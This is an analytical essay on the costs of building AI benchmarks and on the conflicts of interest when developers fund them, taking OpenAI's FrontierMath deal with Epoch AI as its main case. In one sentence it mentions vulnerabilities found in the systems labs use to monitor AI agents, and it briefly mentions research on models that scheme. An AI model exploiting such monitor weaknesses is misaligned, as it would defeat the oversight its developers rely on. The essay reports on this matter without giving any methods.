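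Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues (2025), in *GDPval*, describe a benchmark of 1,320 tasks from 44 occupations that OpenAI built itself. They write that the professionals who wrote the tasks were well paid, but they don't give the amount. They estimate the value of each task by multiplying the time it takes by the median wage in the occupation. The average is $391, so paying someone to do every task once would cost about $517,000.

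Each GDPval task also went through five human reviews on average. Patwardhan and colleagues estimate that the time an expert needs to assess a model's work costs $86. If each review cost the same, the reviews would add about $568,000, bringing the total to roughly $1.1 million. That is probably too low, because these professionals averaged 14 years of experience and would normally earn more than the median. Adamczewski guessed that OpenAI spent millions of dollars.

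Developers probably also push up what everyone else has to pay experts. On its recruitment page *Senior Software Engineer*, Surge AI, which supplies data to AI labs, offers $100 to $150 an hour or more for building benchmarks and training environments. A nonprofit that wants to hire the same engineers has to match that rate or persuade them to work for less. If independent builders can't afford these experts without developers' money, competition from developers may be one reason.

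### An estimate for FrontierMath

The best available estimate of FrontierMath's cost is $400,000 to $2 million, which a LessWrong commenter worked out from Epoch's job postings. Epoch offered a project lead $200,000 a year for about seven months, which the commenter rounded down to $100,000. Contributors would get $300 to $1,000 per problem, and those working full-time would also get $2,000 a month. The commenter assumed the benchmark had about 1,000 problems.

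OpenAI commissioned only 300. The table redoes the estimate for that number and keeps the commenter's other assumptions.

| | Low | Middle | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| Project lead | $100,000 | $100,000 | $100,000 |
| 300 problems at $300, $500 or $1,000 each | $90,000 | $150,000 | $300,000 |
| Base pay for 0, 10 or 60 full-time contributors over three months | $0 | $60,000 | $360,000 |
| Subtotal | $190,000 | $310,000 | $760,000 |
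| Overhead at 0%, 30% or 50% | $0 | $93,000 | $380,000 |
| **Total** | **$190,000** | **$403,000** | **$1,140,000** |

This is still an outsider's estimate, and both figures are doubtful. The high figure is based on 60 mathematicians working full-time for three months to produce five problems each. The commenter's version had 60 people for 1,000 problems, and the same ratio would give 18 people for 300, lowering the high total to $762,000. The low figure includes no overhead and no staff apart from the project lead.

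OpenAI may have paid more than any of these totals, because Epoch AI aims to charge consultants' rates and uses any profit mainly to subsidize its public research. The estimate also leaves out the cost of later repairs, such as Epoch AI's corrections in 2026.

Even so, the estimate helps show whether Epoch needed a developer's money. The range is 5% to 28% of Coefficient Giving's $4.1 million grant to Epoch in 2024. Epoch could probably have paid for the problems at the low end by cutting back a little elsewhere, but at the high end it would have had to give up a large part of its other work.

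Tier 4 problems cost much more each than the first 300. Scientific American reports that each problem o4-mini couldn't solve earned its author $7,500. If all 50 problems in the tier earned the reward, the total was $375,000, more than the highest estimate of Epoch's total per-problem payments for the first 300. The comparison isn't quite fair, because the first 300 included many easier problems, but it fits the claim that harder problems cost more.

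The next table puts the building costs on a common scale.

| Benchmark | Cost per task | What the figure covers |
|---|---|---|
| Humanity's Last Exam (2025) | $200 | Prize money averaged over all the public questions |
| GDPval (2025) | About $820 | Doing the task once and reviewing it five times, at median wages |
| METR's software tasks (2025) | $850–$1,700 | Base pay for human attempts, averaged over the 148 tasks that people tried |
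| FrontierMath, first 300 problems (2024) | $630–$3,800 | Outsider's estimate of payments, project lead and overhead |
| FrontierMath Tier 4 (2025) | $7,500 | The author's reward |

Each of these benchmarks seems to have cost between $100,000 and a few million dollars. That is a lot for a university research group, but a large foundation or a government could pay that if it wanted to.

### The cost of running a benchmark

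Once a benchmark exists, someone has to pay to test each new model on it. *Benchmarking Costs Climb*, a 2025 article from the education company DeepLearning.AI, reports that Artificial Analysis, an independent testing firm, spent $109 to run seven popular benchmarks on GPT-4o and $2,767 to run them on o1. o1, which writes out a long chain of reasoning before it answers, produced about eight times as much text, and each unit of text cost more. The article calls on the AI industry to support independent testers. It also discloses that Andrew Ng, DeepLearning.AI's founder, is an investor in Artificial Analysis.

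A few thousand dollars per model is still cheap compared with writing the questions, but long tasks can cost far more. Adamczewski mentioned demonstrations such as Anthropic's attempt to have AI write a C compiler, where a single result might cost tens of thousands of dollars.

Human grading costs even more. For GDPval, Patwardhan and colleagues took three answers from each model on each of 220 tasks, and three experts graded every answer. That makes 1,980 comparisons per model. Each took more than an hour on average, so grading one model took about 2,000 hours of expert time or more. At $86 per comparison, grading would cost about $170,000 per model, or $1.2 million for the seven models they tested, which may be as much as it cost to write and review all the tasks.

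OpenAI trained an automated grader to reduce this cost. It agreed with human experts 66% of the time, while the experts agreed with each other 71% of the time, but Patwardhan and colleagues don't regard it as a full substitute. Adamczewski suggested getting expert grading from academic reviewers, who would spend 5% or 10% of their reviewing time on AI-written work. He added that AI labs might pay them well for it.

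Cottier, in *Rising Cost of Evaluations, Falling Cost of Intelligence*, estimates that thorough and timely evaluation of new models may cost millions of dollars a year. But he finds that the price of reaching a given level of performance falls by a factor of 9 to 900 each year. Even at the slowest rate, a test that costs $90,000 today would cost $10,000 in a year, so an evaluator with little money could wait.

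If evaluators waited, the public would learn what the models can do only after many people could afford to use them. Cottier worries about this because cheap access spreads a new capability widely. So running costs support the claim that evaluators need a lot of money for *early* results, but they don't show that the money has to come from developers. In July 2026, for example, Coefficient Giving gave Epoch $600,000 for its computing budget, according to Epoch AI.

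### Whether the benefits keep pace

Higher costs justify looking for richer funders only if the benchmarks are worth the money. Epoch AI's Adamczewski suspects that the benefits will rise as fast as the costs, and imagines a world in which models have saturated every benchmark except one team's. That team's benchmark would be extremely valuable, since nobody else could tell which new model was better.

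Developers would be the most obvious buyers in that world, because they need to know whether their latest model is an improvement. This strengthens the case for their money, since they would have the means to pay and the strongest motive. But they would also have a motive to keep the benchmark to themselves, and then the public would get little of the benefit that justified the cost.

Burnham suggested measuring benchmark budgets against AI companies' revenue, and by that measure even the high estimates look small. He noted that some companies now have annual budgets in the tens of billions of dollars. Just 0.1% of $10 billion is $10 million, almost nine times the high estimate for the first 300 FrontierMath problems. A company could pay that voluntarily, or a government could collect it as a tax and give it to independent benchmark builders.

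Burnham also doubts that money is the main constraint. It used to be easy to make a benchmark on which models scored close to zero, he said, but now builders have to be cleverer about finding tasks that models can't do. A good idea for a task could save a builder from buying hundreds of expensive questions.

### Getting the money in time

Money can speed up a benchmark's development if people can work on different parts at once. Adamczewski did most of the engineering for MirrorCode and thinks that three full-time engineers would have made the project much faster. Models had mastered many of its early tasks before release. With a larger budget, Epoch might have published the benchmark while more of the tasks were still hard.

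More money doesn't always help this much. Many mathematicians can prepare problems for FrontierMath: Open Problems at the same time, but Burnham reviews every problem. If Epoch doubled the number of contributors without adding reviewers, much of the extra work would wait for him. Finding good ideas for problems is also slow, and he said AI systems aren't yet much help with it.

Builders can also reduce the risk of being too late by starting small. Burnham recommends publishing a few tasks from the harder end of a planned benchmark and seeing how models do before paying for the rest. If models solve them immediately, the builder can drop the project having spent very little. A modest grant might therefore be enough to find out whether a large benchmark is worth building.

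The argument from time also depends on developers deciding faster than other funders. They may, since a company can approve a contract without a public call for proposals. But Epoch's account of its search for FrontierMath funding gives no dates, so it isn't evidence that a foundation would have taken longer than OpenAI.

### What a sponsor adds besides money

Two of the benefits Epoch AI claimed for the partnership, technical expertise and greater impact, are not financial. It might value them because its general policy is to look for partners it can learn from and to prefer organizations that make important decisions about AI, since those organizations can tell it which questions matter most.

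Epoch doesn't say what OpenAI's expertise consisted of. A developer could help in at least one way that a foundation couldn't, by testing draft problems on its unreleased models. Suppose a mathematician writes a problem that every public model fails but that a model due out in three months can solve. That model's developer could warn the benchmark's builder before the builder paid for a hundred similar problems. But a developer could offer this help without paying for the benchmark or owning any of the problems.

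The claim about impact is plausible too. OpenAI's o3 announcement gave FrontierMath far more attention than most mathematics research gets. But a developer can use a benchmark without sponsoring it. Google DeepMind wanted a FrontierMath score even though OpenAI, its rival, had paid for the problems. A benchmark that can distinguish between the best models may attract developers regardless of who funded it.

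The remaining premise is that a sponsored benchmark is better than none. Adamczewski has made a similar point about flawed benchmarks in general, asking critics to "think about how unhappy you'd be if you had nothing at all." The premise is stronger if, as Burnham assumes, the companies have well-funded benchmarks of their own and don't depend on what small outside groups produce. If outsiders built nothing, the companies would still know a good deal about their models, but everyone else would have to rely on what the companies told them.

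But builders can usually make a smaller benchmark without a developer's money. Under the middle estimate for FrontierMath, without the full-time contributors, a builder with $200,000, about half the middle total, could pay the project lead, cover 30% overhead and still buy about 108 problems at $500 each. This benchmark would be worse than the larger one at telling similar models apart, but it would still have been hard in 2024, and a funder with no models to test could have paid for it.

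## The case that a sponsor's access spoils the benchmark

A sponsored benchmark is better than none only if people can believe its scores. OpenAI showed the trouble with relying on a developer's own figures on September 3, 2026, when it announced its model GPT-6 Astra and then changed some of the scores in the announcement. Fortune (2026) compared snapshots of the page and found that a score for Anthropic's rival model Fable 5.1 was 87.8% shortly after publication, 78% three hours later and 83% the next day. Astra's score on ARC-AGI-3 was 98.6% in the draft sent to journalists and 99.99% on the live page. OpenAI replied that adjustments are normal because it always verifies scores before publication, and that the ARC Prize Foundation had measured 99.9% in one configuration.

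A reader who distrusted OpenAI could look up the Foundation's figure, because the Foundation chose the games and ran the test itself. An outside benchmark is useful because it provides this independent check on a company's claims. The check loses some of its independence when a developer can see the tasks, owns them or can veto what the builder publishes. The score may still be accurate, but readers have to trust the developer to believe it, which the benchmark was supposed to make unnecessary. The argument therefore doesn't depend on anyone cheating. It also implies that a sponsored benchmark can be worse than none if people trust its scores more than a press release without good reason.

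Many scholars accept the principle. *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* (2026) cites a growing literature that holds that evidence about a model is credible only if outsiders can examine the model independently of its developer. Branford and Kraft (2026), in *The Benchmark Trap*, apply the principle to FrontierMath and conclude that the deal between OpenAI and Epoch AI "invalidates the very idea of AI evaluation."

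That goes too far, since Epoch could still test any company's models and publish the scores. Branford and Kraft's other example also weakens the case against sponsorship in particular. Yann LeCun, formerly Meta's chief AI scientist, said that Meta's team had "fudged" Llama 4's results a little by using different models for different benchmarks, which didn't require sponsoring a benchmark.

Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026) take a milder view in *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*. They want governments and philanthropies to fund evaluation outside the leading AI companies, using hidden test sets with strict access controls. But they name Epoch among the organizations already doing part of this work, so they evidently don't think the FrontierMath agreement disqualified it.

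### How a sponsor can do harm

A sponsor can damage a benchmark in at least five ways, and only two of them require it to see the problems.

| Harm | What the sponsor needs |
|---|---|
| It measures its progress against the problems while developing a model | Access |
| It gets better terms than its rivals | Access that rivals lack |
| It influences what the benchmark tests | A say in the order, which money can buy |
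| It controls what the public learns about the deal | A contract term, which money can buy |
| The builder favors it in the hope of another contract | Money |

Repeated testing can inflate a score even if the developer never trains on a problem. Suppose OpenAI has 20 versions of a model, each of which would solve 20% of problems like FrontierMath's on average. It tests them on 237 problems and releases the version with the highest score. The standard error of each score is 2.6 percentage points, and the best of 20 independent scores is on average about 1.9 standard errors above the true value. OpenAI would therefore announce a score of about 25%, but testing the model on new problems would reveal a score of about 20%. Real versions of a model resemble one another, so the effect would be smaller.

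Epoch AI's *Evaluating Gemini 2.5 Deep Think's math capabilities* reports that most developers could see only the 12 public problems, far fewer than OpenAI. Google's Deep Think still set a record in that evaluation, with 29% on the older tiers and 10% on Tier 4, so OpenAI's access hadn't kept it ahead. That access may have raised the scores of OpenAI's models by a few points, but outsiders can't tell how many.

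Influence over the tasks is harder to spot, because an honest choice can also tilt a benchmark. *Benchmarking is Broken* (Wohnig, Cheng and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of *Humanity's Last Exam*, whose organizers kept only questions that a handful of chosen models got wrong. This puts those models at a disadvantage against any model not used as a filter. Suppose models A and B each solve half of 200 draft questions, and whether A solves a question is independent of whether B does. If the builder throws out every question A solved, A scores 0% on the remaining 100 and B scores about 50%, although the two are equally good.

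A sponsor would lose if the builder filtered draft questions with the sponsor's own model, so it could gain by suggesting a rival's model instead. Nothing suggests that OpenAI tried to steer FrontierMath in this way, but readers can't rule it out because the company's technical help remains unexplained.

Control over what is disclosed affects how much weight people give a score. In December 2024, the blogger thezvi quoted a thread about o3 that described FrontierMath as one of two test sets that were "strongly guaranteed uncontaminated." Hardly anyone outside the two organizations knew then that OpenAI had most of the answers. OpenAI could have paid for the same secrecy without getting access to any of the problems.

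A builder's hope for another contract is the hardest of these to measure. Dave and colleagues warn that evaluators may face a conflict of interest when the companies they evaluate fund them or buy their services. *Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations* (2026) suggests that disclosure and recusal can manage financial conflicts, but also calls for research on how such conflicts affect AI evaluators' judgment. Recusal would be awkward for a private benchmark like FrontierMath, because if Epoch declined to grade OpenAI's models, OpenAI would be the only other organization with most of the answers.

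A little evidence suggests that payment didn't lead Epoch to hide bad results. xAI paid Epoch to test Grok 4 and gave it computing credits. Epoch says it signed no nondisclosure agreement and publishes all such results. It reported that Grok 4 scored 2% on Tier 4, or one problem out of 48. But everyone would notice if Epoch hid a bad headline score, so favoritism would be more likely to appear in small decisions that outsiders rarely see.

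Epoch made some decisions of this kind in January 2026, when it found faults in two Tier 4 problems. It regraded old answers to one problem, and for the other it reran every model that had scored above 10% on the tier. Each problem was worth about two percentage points, and all the models that gained were OpenAI's. This is probably innocent, since correcting an answer key tends to help the models that can solve hard problems, and Epoch published both the rule and the names of the models. But readers can't check the mathematics of a private problem, so they have to trust that Epoch would have looked as hard for a fault that lowered a rival's score by two points.

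### Romer's argument

Glazer, Epoch's lead mathematician, had written that he believed OpenAI's 25% score because the company had no incentive to lie about it. Romer disputed this in January 2025. He accepted that the reasoning works in academic mathematics, where one exposed lie can end a career. But in a market that a single firm will come to dominate, he argued, a lie only has to go undetected until the firm's lead is unbeatable. Customers who then learn the truth have nobody else to buy from, so the loss of reputation does the firm very little harm.

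If a false benchmark record raised a company's chance of dominating a trillion-dollar market by one percentage point, the record would be worth an expected $10 billion to the company.

Romer identified a motive for OpenAI to lie but had no evidence that it had lied. His argument also assumes that one company will quickly dominate the market, and OpenAI was still comparing its models with Anthropic's in September 2026. A weaker version of the argument doesn't require a monopoly. Dave and colleagues note that investors move capital toward companies with high scores, so a company could raise money on a false score and keep the money after the score is corrected.

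Romer also attacked the holdout set, whose problems OpenAI would receive without solutions. He suggested that OpenAI could get the answers by paying the mathematicians who had written the problems for Epoch, and compared the company to a rich student called Sam who gets the exam questions in advance and hires help to prepare the answers. He concluded from all this that OpenAI was "certainly" not going to let Glazer independently assess o3.

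This conclusion was odd, because the Epoch AI statement Romer was discussing also confirmed Epoch's right to publish its own tests. He must have expected OpenAI to get around that term, or Epoch not to use it.

### What Epoch found when it tested o3

Epoch published its own score for o3 on April 18, 2025, the same week OpenAI released the model. o3 solved about 10% of the problems, compared with the 25% OpenAI had announced in December. Crouse (2025) reported in *OpenAI's o3* that o3 also scored below two smaller OpenAI models. One of them, o4-mini, had the highest score, between 15% and 19%.

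The two o3 scores came from different tests of different models. ARC Prize's *Analyzing o3 and o4-mini with ARC-AGI* (2025) is the best source on how the models differed. OpenAI invited the ARC Prize Foundation to test a preview of o3 on ARC-AGI-1, an older set of visual puzzles, for the December announcement. The Foundation tested the released version in April.

| | o3 preview, December 2024 | Released o3, April 2025 |
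|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath | Over 25%, in OpenAI's own test | About 10%, in Epoch's test |
| FrontierMath problems | Possibly an early set of 180 | 290 |
| ARC-AGI-1, in the Foundation's tests | 76% with less computing power, 88% with more | 41% at low reasoning effort, 53% at medium |
| Computing power per answer | Up to a level unavailable in the released product | The product's normal settings |

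OpenAI confirmed to the Foundation that the released o3 was a different model, tuned for chat and other products. Epoch AI offered three further explanations for the gap on FrontierMath: OpenAI might have used better software around the model, given it more computing power, or tested it on the smaller set of problems.

If the larger set kept all the old problems, the change of problems can't explain the whole gap. A score of 25% on 180 problems means 45 correct answers, and a model that solved those 45 and failed every new problem would still score 15.5% on the larger set. At least part of the fall must then have come from the model or the way the testers ran it.

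The ARC results make this more believable. The same organization tested both versions of o3 on hidden tasks that OpenAI didn't own, and the score still fell a long way from the preview to the released model. The comparison isn't perfect, because OpenAI said it had trained the preview on 75% of the ARC-AGI-1 dataset and hadn't directly trained the released model on it. Some of the preview's advantage may have come from practice on similar puzzles.

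A second gap suggests that the testing setup also mattered a lot. OpenAI reported 32% on FrontierMath for o3-mini, while Epoch measured 11%, according to the online post *Don't over-update on FrontierMath results*. Epoch gave the same possible reasons for this gap and added that it lacked "full insight" into OpenAI's methods.

Epoch's test refutes Romer's prediction. Epoch, the sponsor's contractor, tested the sponsor's new model and published a score less than half the sponsor's own in the week the model went on sale. This is also decent evidence that Epoch would not withhold bad results to keep a client.

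But Romer's argument about timing still holds. Epoch's score came 17 weeks after OpenAI's, which might be long enough for a company to use a deceptive score to close a funding round or win a large customer. Epoch also tested a different model. OpenAI never released the December preview, so outsiders have never been able to rerun the test and check its 25% score.

Nor was the April test the one Glazer had promised, because it used the 290 private problems, all of which OpenAI could read.

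Epoch AI later published results that come closer to answering Romer's complaint. On Tiers 1–3, GPT-5.4 Pro solved 52% of the problems for which OpenAI had solutions and 42% of the others. On Tier 4, it solved 25% of the problems OpenAI could see and 55% of the 20 held-out problems, which OpenAI couldn't see. Neither gap was statistically significant. The Tier 4 pattern was the same for an earlier model, GPT-5 Pro. Epoch AI found that it solved eight problems at least once and that five of them were held out, compared with the three or four expected from an even spread.

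These figures are evidence against OpenAI's models having memorized the benchmark, but they don't rule out a moderate advantage. For Tiers 1–3, the standard error of the 10-point gap is about 7.5 points, if the two groups of problems are equally hard. The true advantage from having the solutions could be zero or as much as 25 points. Larger holdout sets would have narrowed this range, but it is now too late for them to help. OpenAI reported in September 2026 that GPT-6 Astra had scored 98% on Tier 4, which leaves almost no room for a difference between the problems OpenAI could see and those it couldn't.

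### Sponsors and drug trials

Nobody has measured how much sponsorship changes AI benchmark results in general, but medical researchers have studied a similar question for decades. In a typical study, they collect the trials of a class of drugs, sort them by who paid, and count how often each group reports favorable results. *Epistemic Corruption, the Pharmaceutical Industry, and the Body of Medical Science* describes the largest synthesis, a 2017 review by Cochrane, a network that produces systematic reviews of medical evidence. The review included 75 such studies, which compared more than 8,000 trials of drugs and medical devices.

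The Cochrane review found that industry-sponsored studies were 27% more likely than others to report that the treatment worked, and 34% more likely to reach a favorable overall conclusion. If 50 out of 100 independent trials found that a treatment worked, about 64 out of 100 sponsored trials would. An earlier version of the review found both differences in the same direction. According to *How Basic Scientists Help the Pharmaceutical Industry Market Drugs*, that version also found that sponsored studies were less likely to report harms.

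Companies might simply pay for trials of better drugs. That could also explain some of the results in *Industry Involvement and Transparency in the Most Cited Clinical Trials, 2019-2022*. Among 409 trials with industry money, the results favored the sponsor in 92% of those that industry funded alone and 80% of those with mixed funding. A company may be willing to pay the full cost of a trial it expects to succeed. The study also found no clear benefit from outside analysts. Results favored the sponsor in 93% of trials where only industry staff analyzed the data and 87% of the rest, a gap that could be due to chance.

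Drug trials are most comparable to benchmarks in the choices a sponsor makes before anyone collects data. A drug company can pick a weak competing drug or a convenient measure of success, and a developer that commissions a benchmark can ask for subjects its models are good at. Disclosing the funder doesn't reveal these choices. *Factors Associated with Findings of Published Trials of Drug–Drug Comparisons* examined 192 trials that compared statins, a group of cholesterol drugs, with other drugs. Of the 95 that disclosed industry funding, only 20 described the sponsor's role. Epoch's footnote of December 2024 also disclosed the funder without describing its role.

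The comparison with drug trials is weaker once the benchmark exists. Repeating a trial can take years and thousands of patients, and few people will pay for it. A tester with access to the problems and the model can rerun a benchmark in days, and can also run it on every rival's model. A sponsor that exaggerates its score is therefore much more likely to be caught than a drug company that exaggerates its results.

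Rerunning has limits, however. The model must still be available, which the o3 preview wasn't. Rerunning a private benchmark also requires the cooperation of its builder or owner. Wohnig and colleagues object to private benchmarks because only the curator decides who may take the test and how to score it. A rerun also repeats any mistakes in the test itself, such as the ones Epoch AI corrected in June 2026.

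### Who pays the auditor

The drug studies compare trials that companies chose to fund with trials they didn't. An experiment in Gujarat, India, avoided this selection problem by assigning the payment system at random. Esther Duflo, Michael Greenstone, Rohini Pande and Nicholas Ryan described it in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (2013).

Gujarat required many industrial plants to hire private auditors to measure their pollution. Each plant normally chose and paid its own auditor. Researchers worked with the state regulator on a two-year experiment with 473 plants. For about half of them, the regulator assigned auditors at random and paid them a fixed fee from a central pool. Other technicians also repeated some of the auditors' measurements. In the second year, auditors in this group earned more if their readings were accurate.

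Under the normal system, auditors reported that 7% of plants exceeded the limit for particles in smoke, but independent measurements found that 59% did. Auditors under the new system were 80% less likely to falsely report that a plant met the standard, and the plants they audited reduced their pollution.

This experiment is strong evidence that people who check a company's work can skew their findings in favor of the company that hires them. Access to the plant doesn't explain the bias, since any auditor needs it. The experiment therefore suggests that payment alone can do harm, and that withholding a benchmark's problems from a sponsor would leave part of the danger in place.

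Payment may not have been the whole cause, because the new system also changed who chose the auditor and who checked the readings at the same time. If a central pool paid for AI benchmarks but each developer could still choose its builder, the improvement might be much smaller.

Benchmark builders also have less freedom to falsify results than the auditors did. An auditor could write down a false reading that nobody could check the next day, because the smoke was gone. On FrontierMath, a program compares each answer with a stored one, so Epoch would have to falsify a record that it or OpenAI could later check. The comparison with auditors fits better where people grade the answers, or where the builder decides which settings to use and which problems to repair. It also fits a paid evaluation better than a commissioned benchmark, because an evaluator that wants repeat business reports directly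 on its client.

*Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (2026) similarly recommends that evaluators who work inside AI companies keep full editorial control, disclose and manage their conflicts of interest, and avoid significant commercial ties to the developer. Epoch controlled the scores it published for FrontierMath, but its large contract with OpenAI would have failed the last requirement even if OpenAI had never seen any of the problems.

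### The developer's interest in a clean test

Besiroglu defended the agreement in January 2025, replying that AI labs benefit greatly from test sets their models haven't seen. Some critics accepted that a good test is more useful to a company than a memorized score.

This is a good reason to think that OpenAI didn't train on FrontierMath, but the company can satisfy its interest in knowing the truth without telling anyone else. It could set aside 100 of the problems to get an accurate score for its own decisions, tune its models on the others, and publish the score on the full set. Customers would then see an inflated score.

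Drug companies may have a similar pair of interests. *Nonindustry-Sponsored Preclinical Studies on Statins Yield Greater Efficacy Estimates Than Industry-Sponsored Studies* covers experiments on animals, and its title gives the main result, the opposite of what critics of industry would expect. One plausible reason is that companies use animal studies to decide whether to pay for human trials, so an exaggerated result would cost them money. Yet the written conclusions favored the drug in 18 of 19 studies with industry sponsorship, compared with 21 of 28 without. The difference in conclusions could just about be chance, but it is what one would expect if companies wanted accurate data for their own decisions and favorable conclusions in print.

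## How evaluators have justified taking or refusing the money

Evaluators differ on whether to take money from the companies they test, and how much. METR takes no cash from AI companies. SecureBio, which tests whether models could help someone misuse biology, sometimes asks companies to cover its costs. Apollo Research, which studies whether models scheme against their developers, asks for the market price, and Epoch AI aims to charge at least as much as industry consultants. Most of their rules concern fees for testing models, since few evaluators build benchmarks commissioned by developers. The conflict of interest is much the same in both cases, because the client has a stake in the score.

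### Epoch AI's questions for a partner

Before Epoch AI works with an organization, it asks whether the organization makes important decisions and whether Epoch can learn from it. It also asks whether the project will deepen its understanding of AI, whether it can release the work, whether it will have full editorial independence over anything it publishes, and whether it is getting a good deal.

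The preference for public release has exceptions, such as advice to governments on sensitive topics. Some clients get a mixture of private and public work. When the British research agency ARIA commissioned work on computing trends, Epoch AI gave it short private reports and published the underlying data.

Sevilla's June 2025 list had only five questions and omitted the one about editorial independence. That question would have been useful in 2024, when Epoch signed a contract that let OpenAI decide when its name became public.

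Epoch uses "a good deal" to mean a price that doesn't accidentally subsidize the client. If a project costs Epoch $800,000 and it charges OpenAI only $500,000, donations would have to cover the other $300,000. People who gave to a nonprofit would then be helping to pay for work ordered by one of the world's richest companies. If Epoch charged $1 million instead, it would have $200,000 left for research that anyone can read, but some of that research would then depend on clients coming back.

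Sevilla's main reservation about working with AI labs was secrecy. In June 2025, Epoch was considering whether to test unreleased models for them and worried that nondisclosure agreements would stop it from sharing what it learned. The worry was reasonable, because OpenAI's outside assessors sign such agreements, and the company reviews and approves what they publish to check confidentiality and accuracy, according to its *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025).

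### Epoch's promises and its record

After the FrontierMath dispute, Epoch AI promised to keep ownership of its future benchmarks and give AI companies equitable access, by publishing a benchmark or selling access to any company that wants it. It also promised to tell all contributors who was funding a benchmark and to name the funders at release.

FrontierMath: Open Problems follows the rules on ownership and access, because Epoch owns it and any company can buy the programs that check solutions. The promise came too late for Tier 4, which Epoch was already preparing for OpenAI.

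Epoch has made a broader commitment to disclose "any research sponsorship and data access agreements with industry." It largely does this through a public list of 17 engagements. Eight are for AI developers: three each for OpenAI and Google DeepMind, and one each for xAI and Anthropic. The Anthropic entry, from 2024, is a small pilot for a new benchmark, so OpenAI wasn't the only developer Epoch worked with on benchmarks that year.

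The list has two weaknesses. Epoch AI says it may leave out engagements worth less than $30,000, which seems to conflict with the word "any." A developer could buy three evaluations at $25,000 each without appearing on the list, although Epoch might still name it in the published results. The list also omits the price of all 17 engagements, although the same page gives amounts for nearly all donations.

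The prices matter because they would show how much Epoch depends on each client. An institute with an income of $10 million a year can lose $300,000 from OpenAI without much trouble, but losing $3 million could mean dismissing staff. Epoch says that most of its funding comes from grants and donations, but a client that supplied far less than half of its income could still be very hard to lose.

### METR's refusal

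METR has become stricter about whose money it will take. Its founder, Beth Barnes, described an earlier policy in a fundraising appeal, *FYI*, probably in 2025. METR had not accepted payment from frontier labs for running evaluations, but it was open to donations from individual lab employees other than senior decision-makers, as long as those donations made up less than half of its funding.

Gifts from AI company employees don't come from the company itself, but these employees often own shares that could lose value after a damaging evaluation. With a budget of $10 million, METR could have taken almost $5 million from such employees under its cap. Barnes didn't claim that the cap solved this problem, and cited the donations as an example of METR's conflicting incentives.

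METR no longer takes this money. According to *Why donate?*, METR cannot accept donations made by, or "at the direction of", employees of frontier AI companies. Without the quoted words, an employee could ask a charitable fund to send the gift. The rule doesn't seem to cover former employees, who may still own a lot of shares.

METR now says more broadly that it has not accepted funding from AI companies, whereas Barnes had mentioned only payment for evaluations. METR does not promise to refuse such funding in the future, but its rule on employees' donations is firmer.

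METR says it relies on independent funders because their money has been crucial for pursuing the most promising research and because independence helps keep its research accurate. The first reason applies even if scores are unbiased, because a company that orders an evaluation usually has a say in its subject. An honest evaluator with only corporate clients might therefore never study questions those clients would prefer to avoid.

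Refusing the money makes it harder to hire. Barnes wrote that METR needed researchers who might otherwise work at the labs, and that fundraising partly limited its recruiting because AI companies were offering "skyrocketing" pay. METR seems to have coped, since its *Updates* reports commitments of around $71 million over six months of 2026 and its *Careers* offers base salaries competitive with those at top AI labs. An evaluator that donors have never heard of might find the same policy much harder to fund.

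METR's policy is to reduce conflicts of interest where it can and disclose the rest in its reports on companies. It doesn't make everything public. *How we protect confidential information* (2026) explains that METR sorts information, including information about funding and relationships with labs, into six levels of confidentiality. An organization that handles companies' private information can't avoid some secrecy, but readers then have to trust METR to judge which of its conflicts they need to know about.

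### Whether free tokens are a form of payment

METR does accept "significant free tokens" from AI companies. Tokens are the small pieces of text that developers count to measure and charge for the use of their models. METR has long accepted this kind of support. It acknowledged in *Clarifying METR's Auditing Role* that Anthropic, OpenAI and other companies had given it compute credits and some access to non-public models.

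OpenAI regards this kind of support as compensation. It says it offers all its outside assessors compensation, which can be direct payment, help with the cost of using its models, or both. Some assessors decline. By OpenAI's definition, METR turns down cash but still accepts a form of compensation.

The definition is reasonable when an evaluator would otherwise have bought the tokens. Suppose an evaluator has $10 million in donations and needs $2 million worth of tokens for the year. If developers supply the tokens free, it can spend all $10 million on staff and other costs, just as it could if they had given it $2 million in cash. METR uses its free tokens for engineering and general research as well as evaluations, so at least some of them probably replace tokens it would have bought. METR does not state their value in its public description of its funding.

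Free tokens are worth less than cash to an evaluator that would have run fewer tests at full price. METR's free tokens also come from several competing companies, so it could lose one company's support and keep the rest.

Access to unreleased models creates a more serious dependence than free use of public ones. If OpenAI stopped giving METR free use of a public model, a foundation could pay the bill, but only OpenAI can provide access to its unreleased models. Paying full price for every token would not solve this problem, because OpenAI could still refuse to sell.

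A benchmark builder that tests only public models therefore depends less on developers than METR does. It can buy what it needs, and free credits make it about as dependent as a donation of the same value would. An evaluator that wants to test models before release needs the developer's cooperation, whatever its funding policy.

Personal connections can also make an evaluator reluctant to criticize a company. Gyges (2026), in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, argues that METR is not meaningfully independent of Anthropic and that Anthropic could take away any authority METR has there. The article quotes METR's disclosure that some of its staff have strong social ties to AI company employees, and that it works from a research center that also hosts some lab staff. Gyges points out that people would generally see a conflict of interest if an accountant had lived with or dated the people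 under audit.

This is a fair objection to treating METR as a regulator, but the disclosure isn't evidence that friendship has changed METR's findings. METR has published some unwelcome findings. In 2026 it announced that it had helped find new vulnerabilities in the systems Anthropic and OpenAI use to monitor their AI agents. But the companies could use those findings to fix the faults, so the findings don't show what METR would do with a result that could only hurt a company that gives it access.

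### Market price or cost price

Apollo Research, which Marius Hobbhahn left Epoch as a co-founder to start, defends charging developers more openly than any of the others. *Our Norms on Security, Science Communication and Conflicts of Interest* (2025) says that Apollo generally asks the parties it works for to pay a fair market price. Apollo wants evaluation to become an industry like more established ones, and believes that evaluators should be fairly paid. It allows that another payment system may be better once the industry has matured.

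OpenAI makes a similar argument as a buyer of evaluations. It says it offers compensation because the organizations that assess its models need to be well funded and sustainable. The argument is strongest for evaluators that donors won't support, but it also supports an arrangement in which evaluators depend on the companies they evaluate for their survival.

Apollo tries to limit the danger by accepting only payment for specific work, and no other grants or investments, from organizations it evaluates or expects to evaluate. Outsiders could in principle compare a fee with the work done. A gift has no obvious correct size, so a company could give $1 million one year and nothing the next without having to explain why.

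The ARC Prize Foundation accepted donations from five AI labs whose models it may test, which Apollo's rule would forbid. METR's policy would in turn forbid Apollo's fees. Each organization has ruled out a way of taking money that another considers safe, and none has published evidence that its own choice produces less biased results.

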